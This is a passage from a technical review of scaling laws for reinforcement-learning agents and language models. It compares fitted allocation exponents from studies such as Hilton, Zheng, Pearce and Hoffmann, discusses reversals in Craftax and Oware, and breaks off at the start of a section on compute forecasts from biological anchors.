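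Even the allocation is only partly predictable. Total data and compute followed the budget closely, but Fu and colleagues describe the best σ and model size for a given budget as "unpredictable". This uncertainty remained after at least 50 repeats of each setting on the crawling task. Many combinations performed almost equally well, so a developer loses little by choosing a slightly wrong one, but the experiments also can't determine a precise counterpart to Hoffmann's allocation exponent.

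## Evidence that scaling can saturate or reverse

The allocation laws above imply that the best model size grows with compute. Once a larger model has enough compute to overtake a smaller one, it should stay ahead. Researchers who hold the third view doubt that this is true everywhere. In the strong form of this view, no single law covers arbitrary environments, because an environment's rules can change what is worth learning partway through training. A counterexample refutes a law, rather than just showing its limits, only if it falls within the range the law covers and persists when performance is measured on another scale.

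### A smaller model overtakes a larger one in Craftax

In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues compared two model sizes and found that the larger scored higher at 10^14 FLOPs, the smaller at 3×10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. This reversal occurred below the range of their fitted Elo ratings, which starts at 10^15 FLOPs.

Hoffmann's formula rules this out. Take two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters, where N₂ is larger, and train both with the same compute C. Since D = C/(6N), their losses differ by

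L₁ − L₂ = A·(N₁^(−α) − N₂^(−α)) − B·(6/C)^β·(N₂^β − N₁^β)

The first term is the larger model's advantage from its size, which doesn't depend on compute. The second is the smaller model's advantage from seeing more data, which shrinks as compute grows. The difference can therefore change sign only once, when the larger model moves ahead and stays ahead. Hilton's formula for intrinsic performance has the same structure and limitation. Stretching or squeezing the scale of returns wouldn't remove this limitation, because it wouldn't change which model is ahead at each budget.

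The likely cause is an unusual rule on the first level of Craftax. On most levels, an agent has to defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level, the door to the dungeon is open from the start, so fighting is optional, though it still earns rewards. The door is hard to reach because it is surrounded by stone in the middle of a mountain, so agents learned to fight first. Up to 10^14 FLOPs, agents of every size rarely entered the dungeon. At 3×10^14 FLOPs, they had learned to enter it and were avoiding fights.

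Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the agent didn't need a larger network because it was replacing one skill with another and reused the capacity it had devoted to fighting. In their explanation, the smaller model benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. The success rates for the two skills fit this conjecture, but they don't show how the networks used their capacity.

One reversal refutes the claim that the best model size always grows with compute in every environment. It is weaker evidence against a scaling law for Craftax that starts at 10^15 FLOPs. The rule that makes fighting optional applies only to the first level, so it shouldn't cause another reversal deeper in the dungeon. Still, a developer with only the results at 10^14 FLOPs would have expected the larger model to stay ahead, and some other rule could cause a similar reversal at a budget nobody has tried.

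### How one skill can block another

Zheng and colleagues connect the reversal with ray interference, a learning problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues trace to two conditions in *Ray Interference* (2019). Skills share parameters, so improving one can make another worse. The agent's own behaviour also produces its training data, so it learns slowly about anything it does badly.

The effect has been worked out exactly for a small problem with two situations and two actions. Each situation has one correct action, which earns a reward of 1. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy for a situation in proportion to J·(1 − J), where J is the probability that the agent acts correctly in that situation. The factor 1 − J appears because less remains to be learned as the agent improves. The factor J appears because the agent receives a reward only when it chooses correctly. In supervised learning,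 the correct answer is always available, so the factor J disappears.

The two situations also share one parameter, which favours the same action in both. Writing u for J·(1 − J), the rates of learning are

rate of J₁ = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

rate of J₂ = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

Suppose an agent acts correctly with probability J₁ = 0.1 in one situation and J₂ = 0.3 in another. J₂ then rises at a rate of 0.069 while J₁ falls at a rate of 0.003. Learning the stronger skill suppresses the weaker one until the agent has nearly mastered the stronger one. By then, the agent so rarely acts correctly in the first situation that it has little to learn from. At J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.99, the two rates add up to about 0.0002, compared with 0.125 when both probabilities are 0.5. The agent's score therefore stays almost flat for a long time before it rises again.

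In simulations, 20 per cent of runs passed through a plateau where the combined rate was below 10^−5. With eight situations, there were more plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. The problem disappeared when the team gave each situation its own network, collected experience by acting at random, or trained on the correct answers.

These results are exact only for the small problem. Schaul and colleagues believe that interference is common in neural networks and call the same pattern "likely" in larger agents that learn from their current behaviour. Applying the idea to Craftax is a further inference. The theory explains why an agent might learn skills one at a time, with a plateau in between, but not why a small network should overtake a large one. The explanation for the overtaking rests on Zheng and colleagues' conjecture about capacity. They expect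 that a different learning algorithm might scale differently, but they have not compared algorithms.

### Games in which larger networks play worse

Neumann and Gros found a more lasting reversal in board games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, they examine why playing strength follows a power law in network size and why it stops doing so in some games.

Neumann and Gros start from Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the n-th most common word in a text is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α close to 1. They counted how often each position occurred in AlphaZero's training games of Connect Four and Pentago and found the same pattern, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0.

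A game's branching explains most of this. Suppose players choose at random among b moves on every turn and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After d moves there are b^d possible positions, and each occurs in one game out of b^d. The number of more common positions is also roughly proportional to b^d, so frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. In this idealised game, the frequencies form steps around a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the rules of a real game smooth out the steps.

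An earlier theory of language models, the quantization model, shows how such frequencies could lead to a scaling law. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, starting with the one it needs most often. Each skill takes up the same amount of capacity and reduces the loss by the same amount whenever the network needs it. After n skills, the loss that remains above the irreducible level E comes from all the rarer ones:

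L − E ∝ (n+1)^(−α) + (n+2)^(−α) + … ∝ n^(−(α−1))

If n is proportional to model size N, the loss falls as N^(−(α−1)).

AlphaZero fits this theory only in part. The networks had their lowest loss on the most common positions, as the theory predicts, even though these positions come early in the game and take a conventional solver far longer to evaluate. But the loss rose gradually as positions became rarer instead of jumping where a network ran out of capacity. The formula also works only if α is above 1. With the measured values of 0.8 to 1.0, the sum doesn't converge and the theory predicts no power-law improvement, although the agents did improve with size. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that positions are only a stand-in for skills.

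They also varied how randomly the agents chose moves during play, which changed the Zipf exponent. The scaling exponent for network size changed with it, while the agents' probability of choosing the best moves stayed the same. This supports a causal link between position frequencies and the scaling law. The evidence is weaker for the least random agents, because 75 to 90 per cent of their positions came from a few games that they played repeatedly.

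In Oware and Checkers, playing strength followed a power law in network size and then fell abruptly. Agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so perfect play does not explain the drop, at least in that game. Neumann and Gros attribute the drop to the way these games end. Players remove pieces from the board until one side has none left, so the number of possible positions grows at first and then shrinks, and many games pass through the same few late positions. In Connect Four and Pentago, where players only add pieces, late positions seldom repeat.

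In Oware, late positions are absent from the top ranks but make up more than 80 per cent of positions beyond a certain rank. Larger networks predicted the results of late positions better and those of early positions worse. The largest network's loss on early positions fell during training, then rose again. Accuracy on early positions matters more, because AlphaZero's search can find the best move near the end of a game with little help from the network but depends on it in the opening.

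Neumann and Gros suggest that the largest networks forget the openings because the value of an opening changes as the players improve, while the result of a late position hardly changes. This remains a hypothesis, and the evidence from Checkers is less clear because late positions become more common only gradually. Removing late positions from training would not alone solve the problem.

Results from the two games show that playing strength does not always keep growing as a power of network size. Better training settings raised the ratings in Oware, so the results do not show that the games themselves prevent further growth. The explanation also gives no reason to expect a reversal in chess or Go, because many pieces usually remain on the board when those games end.

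### Formulas that allow for bends

Caballero and colleagues proposed a broken power law whose slope can change, so its curve can rise and then fall. A researcher could use this formula for Oware.

Each bend adds constants to the formula, which makes a good fit less informative because a formula with more constants can fit a wider range of data. Zheng and colleagues fitted their performance law for each game to five budgets. A curve with one bend has six constants, so infinitely many such curves would pass through the same five points and then diverge at larger budgets. Caballero and colleagues reply that real scaling curves often need few bends.

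Even the right formula can't reveal a sharp bend that lies well beyond the data. A bend at compute d multiplies the plain power law by

(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where f sets how gradual the bend is and c₁ is the change in slope. Suppose that c₁ is 0.5 and the largest run uses a tenth of d. For a gradual bend, with f = 1, the factor is 1.1^(−0.5), or 0.95. Careful measurements might detect this difference of 5 per cent. For a sharp bend, with f = 0.1, the factor differs from 1 by about 5×10^−12, which no experiment could detect. An agent that suddenly abandons one skill for another could cause just such a bend.

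Some researchers restrict the formula instead. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits language-model loss with two power laws added together:

L(C) = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

Here f is a second exponent. If b and e are positive, the slope of L − a can only become shallower as compute grows, because the term that shrinks more slowly gradually dominates. The formula has five constants but can't describe a reversal.

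Another response is to report more than one curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods return a single best estimate. A range of plausible curves would at least show developers how little they can infer about a larger run from the existing ones.

### An S-shaped curve for language models

Most current agents are language models trained further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems such as mathematics questions, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that give the right answer.

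Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R over the course of training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C is compute in GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The team measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours across the whole study.

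The curve follows one run of one model on a fixed set of problems, while Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws compare models of many sizes. In *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe calls the laws for reinforcement learning "much messier and bespoke".

The S-curve is closer to the earlier laws than it looks. Let g be the share of the possible gain that the model has made so far, (R − R₀)/(A − R₀). Rearranging the formula gives

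g/(1 − g) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left side has the form of odds, so the S-curve is a power law on a different scale. Hilton and colleagues' result for CoinRun has the same form, with a starting score of 0 and a ceiling at complete success. But in Khatri's formula, the ceiling A has to be estimated from the run.

For the main run, with a model of 8 billion parameters, the team also tried a power law with a ceiling:

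R(C) = A − D/C^B

where D is a constant. When they fitted it to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it put the ceiling at 1.0, although the pass rate actually levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 in both cases. The two formulas become the same at high compute, and the power law recovers the right ceiling if it is fitted only there, but a developer wants the forecast before paying for that part of the run. Since the S-curve has no more constants to fit than the power law, its better forecast isn't the result of extra freedom.

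The team tested the curve by continuing the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate followed the forecast closely. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000. Both extrapolations cover only a factor of two or three in compute, compared with a hundredfold in Zheng and colleagues' largest runs. A curve that is already flattening is also easier to extrapolate.

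The forecasts work only for training methods that remain stable. The formula doesn't predict which methods will, so a developer has to find a stable one first. The team's original method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 per cent of the model's answers were cut off for being too long. Some other methods levelled off early or got worse.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law, which it attributes to Tan and colleagues (2026) among others. In the simpler law, the pass rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

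R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

where b and C_ref are constants. Both laws fitted the training runs with an average R² above 0.99. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because the S-curve is almost a straight line in log C near its midpoint. The table compares the S-curve for B = 1.70, the value from Khatri's main run, with the line tangent to it at its midpoint.

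| Compute | Share of possible gain, S-curve | Share of possible gain, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 76% | 79% |
| 4 × C_mid | 91% | 109% |
| 10 × C_mid | 98% | 148% |

At twice the midpoint compute, the straight line and the saturating curve differ by only three percentage points, which noise could easily hide. At four times the midpoint, the straight line has already passed the curve's ceiling. A straight line may be adequate for a short run, but it can't describe a pass rate indefinitely.

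Zheng and colleagues regard three of the studies in this area as specific to language models, because the studies deal with quantities such as the number of parallel attempts at each problem. The three are Khatri's work, Tan and colleagues' study of mathematical reasoning, and Cheng and colleagues' *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), which concerns the compute spent on generating attempts.

### When a flat pass rate hides progress

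A pass rate, like a win rate against a fixed opponent, has to flatten near 100 per cent even if the model keeps improving. For example, if the odds of solving a problem grow tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, a pass rate of 50 per cent rises to 91, 99 and then 99.9 per cent. This saturation makes the pass rate less useful as a measure but does not refute a scaling law for skill.

Khatri's run differs because it levelled off near 0.65, and the upper limit of the scale can't explain why about a third of the attempts still failed. Part of the reason may be the training method, which compares each attempt with the average of all 16 attempts at the same problem. If all 16 fail, the model has nothing to learn from. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem would fail all 16 attempts about 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, the factor J in Schaul's equations makes an agent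 learn slowly about anything it rarely gets right.

The ceiling also depends on the training method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling of one early version rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a method that led in a short run could fall behind in a longer one. Model size mattered too, as the larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the compute. A flat curve therefore shows only that a particular model has stopped improving with a particular method, and changing either may raise the ceiling.

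A rising pass rate on held-out problems doesn't guarantee improvement on other benchmarks. With small batches, the pass rate kept improving while scores on separate benchmarks stagnated. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the forecast for them didn't extend to other tests.

### Which kind of data has run out

Training can also level off because one kind of data has stopped helping. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways of adding data for language models that use tools: new environments, new tasks, and more attempts at the same tasks. Because the success rate p flattens near 1, the paper defines the loss as −log p and fits a power law with a floor for each kind of data.

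For an 8-billion-parameter model working on mathematics with a coding tool, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments should therefore remove about 25 per cent of the loss above the floor, compared with only 7 per cent for doubling the attempts. When there were few environments, adding tasks barely helped. A developer who combined all three into a single data size D might conclude that training had reached its limit when it only needed new environments.

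The team also varied model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found an exponent of 0.30 ± 0.04. The comparable exponent in Hoffmann's formula, the one for model size, is 0.34. The team instead compared its result with a value of about 0.5 from Hoffmann's study, which is an allocation exponent, and called its own much smaller. The two losses measure different things, but comparing 0.30 with 0.34 gives no evidence that increasing model size helps agents much less than it helps ordinary language models.

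The success rates that He and colleagues publish cast some doubt on their exponents. They report a slope of 0.37 in the loss between 128 and 256 environments. That slope would raise a success rate of 30.4 per cent to about 40 per cent, but the rate was only 31.2 per cent in a preliminary sweep with the same model and tasks. The size law has a similar problem. If N is in billions, its constants give the 8-billion-parameter model a success rate of 57 per cent.

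A test at a larger scale went better. The team fitted its rule for dividing a budget at up to eight times a base amount of compute and tested it at 32 times. The rule predicted a success rate of 51.7 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, and the model reached 51.3 per cent. With the same compute, a model whose budget went mostly to repeated attempts reached 42.9 per cent. This supports the advice to favour variety over repetition, which Lin and colleagues had also given for robot demonstrations. It supports the individual exponents less strongly, because errors in several of them could cancel out in a single forecast.

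## How measurement choices change the fitted exponents

Hoffmann's advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion corresponds to an allocation exponent of 0.5. The exponents reported for agents and world models range from 0.32 to 0.80. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between tasks, but measurement choices can produce gaps nearly as wide. This happened in language modelling, where Kaplan reported 0.73 and Hoffmann reported 0.50 for the same kind of network trained on the same kind of text.

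### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to the embedding table, which Kaplan and colleagues left out when they counted parameters and compute. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were small. In a transformer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width 64 times its depth, the table adds 87 million parameters when the rest of the network has 1 billion, and 19 million when the rest has only 10 million.

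Leaving out the table raises the exponent even if equal scaling is exactly right. Let n be the number of parameters outside the table and T the number inside it. T grows in proportion to the network's width, while n grows as the cube of the width. A 1 per cent increase in n therefore raises the total by g per cent, where

g = (n + T/3)/(n + T)

Under equal scaling, the data also grows by g per cent. Compute without the table is 6nD, which grows by 1 + g per cent, so the apparent exponent is

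a = 1/(1 + g)

For the transformer above, this gives 0.71 when n is 1 million, 0.64 at 10 million, 0.55 at 100 million and 0.51 at 1 billion. A researcher who fits one line through small models would therefore get a value well above 0.5. Pearce and Song's simulation of Kaplan's conditions gives a value close to 0.73.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) explain the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents differently in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result on two collections of web text, then corrected three things. Kaplan's compute count omitted the last layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, was too long for small models. The optimiser settings also needed tuning at each scale. With all three corrected, the exponent agreed with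 Hoffmann's. Careful learning-rate decay turned out not to be essential, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that Kaplan's decay caused the gap.

The methods within Hoffmann's own study disagreed by a smaller amount, with the parametric fit giving an allocation exponent of 0.46 and the other two methods giving 0.50 and 0.49. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from a published plot and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They found α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which give an allocation exponent of 0.51. Hoffmann's constants fitted the recovered points poorly, and the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. At Gopher's compute, the new constants give a best model size of roughly 70 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion from the original parametric fit.

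### The same runs under different fitting methods

Pearce and colleagues applied two of Hoffmann's methods to the same training runs. For policies that receive one embedding per image, the frontier method gave an exponent of 0.66 for optimal model size against compute, and the parametric fit gave 0.47. With ten times the compute, the first exponent implies a model 4.6 times as large and 2.2 times as much data, while the second implies a model 3.0 times as large and 3.4 times as much data. The choice of method therefore determines whether a developer should increase model size or data faster.

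The bias has no consistent direction. For world models with 540 tokens per image, the parametric fit gave an exponent of 0.78, compared with 0.62 from the frontier method. With 256 tokens, the two methods gave similar values, 0.52 and 0.49. The parametric fit uses every point on every training curve, so a poor match far from the frontier can distort the exponent. The frontier method avoids this but relies on fewer points.

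Tuyls and colleagues give 95 per cent confidence intervals for both of the methods they used on policies that imitate a NetHack program:

| Quantity optimised | IsoFLOP profiles | Parametric fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) | 0.590 (0.587 to 0.593) |
| Return | 0.51 (0.43 to 0.59) | 0.605 (0.601 to 0.610) |

The parametric intervals are 20 to 30 times narrower than the isoFLOP intervals. For return, the parametric value lies outside the isoFLOP interval. The isoFLOP result is compatible with an exponent of 0.5, but the parametric result, from the same data, appears to rule it out. As with Hoffmann's original intervals, a narrow interval is poor evidence of accuracy. Tuyls and colleagues recommend choosing the method that better predicts points left out of the fit. This is a sensible check within the measured range, but it doesn't show which method extrapolates better.

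### Snapshots, tuning and early training

An isoFLOP profile needs results at several compute budgets. Researchers can train a separate model for each budget or take snapshots of one long run. Snapshots take less compute, but the learning rate at an early snapshot may still be high because the schedule was set for a longer run. The snapshot then performs worse than a run planned to end there, so short training looks less effective than it is. Hoffmann gave this as the explanation for Kaplan's high exponent.

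Most of the agent studies used snapshots. Pearce and colleagues and Tuyls and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, which reduces the problem. Hilton and colleagues looked for one schedule that worked at many budgets. They ran a program on easy StarPilot that repeatedly tried doubling the batch size and kept the change if it helped. The resulting batch size grew roughly as the number of interactions to the power 0.84. They used the same schedule for all their Procgen games and, with a different starting batch size, for MNIST. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate model for each budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. None of these studies fitted the same reinforcement-learning task using both snapshots and separate runs, so the effect of this choice on the exponent remains unmeasured.

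Tuning problems can remain even with separate runs. Zheng and colleagues used one batch size and one learning rate for all model sizes within each compute budget. At 10^18 FLOPs in StarPilot, for example, networks between 16 and 40 channels wide all used a batch size of 8,192. If wider networks needed a lower learning rate, using the same rate for all of them would favour the narrower ones. Hilton and colleagues lowered the learning rate for wider networks, in proportion to one over the square root of the width, but for Procgen and MNIST they tuned it at only one size.

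The exponent also depends on which part of training is fitted. For MNIST, Hilton and colleagues fitted their law separately to three periods, each ending at eight times as many interactions as the one before. The exponent for interactions, α_E, was much lower in the early and middle periods, especially at short horizons. At a horizon of 1, α_E is 1.05 in the late period, and the allocation exponent is 0.80. If α_E were half as large and the exponent for model size stayed the same, the allocation exponent would be 0.67.

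The team therefore used only the last period for MNIST and left out the first 3 million of 200 million interactions for Procgen. Starting late creates another problem, because the frontier exponent is measured directly only if the models reach the frontier, and many of the large ones did not. In easy FruitBot, the team trained networks of up to 9.9 million parameters, but the largest whose fitted curve touches the frontier within the measured range of performance has 174,672 parameters. The exponent of 0.40 for that game describes frontier models that differ in size by a factor of only nine. For MNIST at a horizon of 256, the largest such network has 987,200 parameters, although the team trained networks of up to about 32 million.

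### What counts as model size

Scaling a network's width and scaling its depth gave different exponents in the same games. Hilton and colleagues found that scaling depth instead of width raised the exponent from 0.43 to 0.63 in hard CoinRun and lowered it from 0.65 to 0.51 in easy StarPilot. Across the six combinations of game and difficulty, the exponent averaged 0.48 for width and 0.54 for depth. The depth experiments used fewer network sizes and were noisier, so these differences may not reflect a real effect of depth.

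The unit used to measure size also mattered in the depth experiments. The team left the final dense layer out of the count because it did not change with depth. That layer would have made up between 16 and 90 per cent of the parameters but at most 2 per cent of the FLOPs. The best networks therefore had much lower parameter counts than in the width experiments, but the two sets of results were much closer in FLOPs per forward pass.

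If the number of FLOPs per parameter is the same at every network size, switching from parameters to FLOPs changes only the coefficient. But in the depth experiments, it falls from about 20,000 FLOPs per parameter per interaction in the shallowest network to 12,000 in the deepest. The exponent for easy StarPilot would be roughly 0.46 if size were measured in FLOPs, instead of 0.51. Kaplan's embedding table has a similar effect, since in both cases part of the network grows at a different rate from the part researchers count.

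### How random seeds limit precision

The number of random seeds per network ranged from one for Dota 2 to ten in Zheng's isoFLOP profiles and 20 for MNIST, where Hilton and colleagues kept the 16 with middling performance. Even ten seeds may not fix an exponent precisely. Zheng and colleagues fitted each allocation law to the best sizes at five budgets, spread over a factor of 100 in compute. Suppose that each best size has a typical error of 31 per cent, the amount by which their law missed the best StarPilot size at 10^18 FLOPs. On a logarithmic scale this is 0.117. The standard error of a fitted slope is the error of one point divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the budgets from their mean:

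0.117/√2.50 = 0.07

They publish no interval for their StarPilot exponent of 0.44. As an illustration only, an interval of two standard errors either side would run from about 0.29 to 0.59, which suggests that the exponent is not clearly different from 0.5.

### The cost of running the environment

All the reinforcement-learning exponents above leave out the cost of simulating the game, which can rival the cost of a small network. Hilton and colleagues extend their law to include it. Let N_e be the size of a network that costs as much per interaction as the environment does. The total cost is then C = (N + N_e)·E, where E is the number of interactions, and the best model size satisfies

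(1 + N_e/N)·α_N·(N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E·(E_c/E)^(α_E)

The extra factor on the left makes a larger network more attractive, because the developer has to pay for the environment in any case. Solving for E and multiplying by N + N_e gives

C ∝ N^(1+α_N/α_E)·(1 + N_e/N)^(1−1/α_E)

The formula for C that Hilton and colleagues print contains a different factor and agrees with their own condition only when N_e is zero.

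When the environment takes substantial compute to run, the relation between N and C is no longer a power law, and its local exponent depends on the budget. With the constants for hard StarPilot, the exponent is 0.54 if the environment uses no compute. It is 0.52 where the network uses ten times as much compute as the environment, 0.44 where the two use the same amount, and 0.38 where the environment uses ten times as much as the network. At large budgets the network uses most of the compute, and the exponent returns to 0.54. A study of small agents in a compute-heavy simulator could therefore find a much lower exponent than a study of large agents in the same simulator.

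The same reasoning applies to any fixed amount of compute per input, such as that used by the convolutional network in Pearce's single-embedding policies. The network applies each weight at many positions in the image, so the formula C = 6ND, which Pearce and colleagues also use for these policies, understates its compute.

### Two measurements of StarPilot

StarPilot is the one reinforcement-learning game for which two teams have published allocation exponents. Almost everything about the measurement differed between Hilton's 0.65 and 0.54 and Zheng's 0.44:

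| | Hilton and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Phasic policy gradient, each interaction used several times | A2C, each frame used once |
| Network | Separate networks for policy and value estimates | One shared body for both |
| Performance measure | Intrinsic performance | Elo rating |
| Fitting method | One law fitted to all learning curves | Parabola at each budget |
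| Runs | Snapshots of one run | Separate run for each budget |
| Seeds | 3 | 10 |
| Model size | Parameters | FLOPs per frame |
| Difficulty | Easy and hard, fitted separately | Not specified |

The two studies differ in too many ways to assign the gap between their exponents to any one difference. Their best network sizes agree better than the exponents do. At 10^17 FLOPs, Hilton's law for hard mode gives a network that uses about 9.2×10^8 FLOPs per interaction in training, and Zheng's gives one that uses about 1.8×10^8 per frame. Hilton's method makes nine forward and seven backward passes per interaction, which take as much compute as 23 forward passes. Zheng's method needs the equivalent of three or four per frame. One forward pass therefore takes about 4×10^7 FLOPs in Hilton's best network and 4 to 6×10^7 in Zheng's. The two laws give networks of similar size at this budget, but the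 sizes would diverge at larger budgets.

### The exponents side by side

The next table collects the main allocation exponents. Where two methods appear, the exponents follow in the same order.

| Study | Task | Method | Measure of size | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Web text | Training curves | Parameters without embeddings | 0.73 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Web text | Frontier; isoFLOP | All parameters | 0.50; 0.49 |
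| Besiroglu and colleagues | Hoffmann's runs | Parametric | All parameters | 0.51 |
| Pearce and colleagues | World model, 256 tokens | Frontier; parametric | Transformer parameters | 0.49; 0.52 |
| Pearce and colleagues | World model, 540 tokens | Frontier; parametric | Transformer parameters | 0.62; 0.78 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Policy, 540 tokens | Parametric | Transformer parameters | 0.32 |
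| Pearce and colleagues | Policy, one embedding | Frontier; parametric | Parameters with image network | 0.66; 0.47 |
| Tuyls and colleagues | NetHack imitation, loss | IsoFLOP; parametric | Parameters in scaled layers | 0.61; 0.59 |
| Tuyls and colleagues | NetHack imitation, return | IsoFLOP; parametric | Parameters in scaled layers | 0.51; 0.605 |
| Hilton and colleagues | Procgen, width | Joint fit to learning curves | Parameters in scaled layers | 0.40 to 0.65 |
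| Hilton and colleagues | Procgen, depth | Joint fit to learning curves | Parameters in scaled layers | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Hilton and colleagues | Dota 2 | Joint fit to learning curves | Parameters in scaled layers | 0.76 |
| Hilton and colleagues | MNIST | Joint fit to learning curves | Parameters in scaled layers | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | Ratio of two fitted exponents | Parameters | 0.62, 0.63 |
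| Zheng and colleagues | StarPilot, Craftax | IsoFLOP on Elo | FLOPs per frame | 0.44, 0.43 |

Dota 2 has the highest exponent among the games, but its fit uses only one seed per network. Replacing intrinsic performance with an exponential function of the TrueSkill rating lowers the exponent to 0.73. For world models and cloned policies, both the image representation and the fitting method affect the fitted exponents.

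### Exponents that should not be compared

Scaling papers report several kinds of exponent, and their values are often similar. In Hoffmann's original parametric fit, for example, 0.34 describes how loss falls with model size, and 0.46 describes how the optimal model size grows with compute.

He and colleagues report a loss exponent of 0.30 for model size. This is the same kind of exponent as Hoffmann's 0.34, but not the same kind as the allocation exponent of 0.5.

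Calculating an allocation exponent requires loss exponents for both model size and data. If compute were proportional to model size times data, as in Hoffmann's derivation, the model-size exponent of 0.30 would imply a different allocation for each of the three kinds of data in the same study. For repeated attempts, which have a data exponent of 0.11, the allocation exponent would be 0.11/(0.11 + 0.30), or 0.27. It would be 0.46 for tasks, which have a data exponent of 0.26, and 0.58 for environments, which have a data exponent of 0.41.

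He and colleagues also derive an allocation exponent of 0.26 for model size, which they compare with Hoffmann's 0.5. The two exponents share a name but rest on different definitions of the budget. Hoffmann's compute is a product of model size and data, while He and colleagues add separate costs for the model, environments, tasks and attempts. Their recipe is also hard to reconcile with that sum. The number of environments grows fastest, as C^0.34, so a budget 32 times as large would buy only about 3.2 times as many environments and even smaller increases in everything else, leaving most of the extra money unspent. Their test at 32 times the base budget supports the allocation they tried there, but it doesn't support treating 0.26 as a counterpart to 0.5.

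### How an error in the exponent grows

Suppose that two fits agree on the best model size at the largest budget measured, but one has an exponent of 0.50 and the other 0.65. If compute then grows by a factor k, their recommended sizes differ by a factor of

k^(0.65−0.50) = k^0.15

The recommended parameter counts differ by a factor of 2.8 after a thousandfold increase in compute and by a factor of 22 after a billionfold increase. The recommended amounts of data differ by the same factors in the opposite direction, so the ratio of data to parameters differs by a factor of 8 in the first case and 500 in the second.

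If Hilton's law for hard StarPilot continues to hold at these scales, a network 2.8 times too large would perform like the best network trained with 59 per cent of the compute, and one 22 times too large would perform like the best network trained with about 2 per cent. An uncertain exponent is therefore tolerable for a moderate extrapolation but not for a very long one. To keep the predicted size within a factor of two after a billionfold increase in compute, the exponent would have to be correct to within 0.033. None of the reinforcement-learning studies has shown that precision.

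### Does 0.5 hold everywhere?

Hilton and colleagues conjecture that careful measurement would give an exponent of about 0.5 in every domain. In support, they cite a theoretical paper, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri and colleagues, 2021). In one regime of that theory, loss falls with the same exponent in model size and in data, which implies that model size and data should scale equally.

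The language-model exponent supports the conjecture, since better counting and tuning moved it from 0.73 to about 0.5. Several agent results are also close to or compatible with 0.5, including those for NetHack return, StarPilot and Craftax. The higher values for Dota 2 and MNIST come from experiments with known weaknesses, but fixing the under-training in MNIST would probably move the long-horizon exponents further from 0.5.

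The strongest evidence against a universal exponent comes from comparisons that kept the method the same. Pearce and colleagues changed only the tokenizer in their experiment with books, and the exponent shifted by 0.22, so careful measurement alone is unlikely to bring every domain to 0.5. The experiment was small, and repeating it at a larger scale would test the conjecture more directly than measuring the exponent in another game.

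An exponent of 0.5 is a reasonable first guess for a new task, but the evidence doesn't justify treating it as a constant. A run far beyond the measured budgets would need a new fit, with well-tuned models both smaller and larger than the best size.

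## What the fits imply for forecasting agent capabilities

Some forecasters have extended scaling laws far beyond any agent that exists, so small errors in an exponent lead to large errors in the forecast. The best-known attempt, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimates how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, one that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast.

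### How biological anchors uses a scaling law

For the cases that most influenced her forecast, Cotra wrote the training compute as a product:

training FLOPs = F × H × K·P^α

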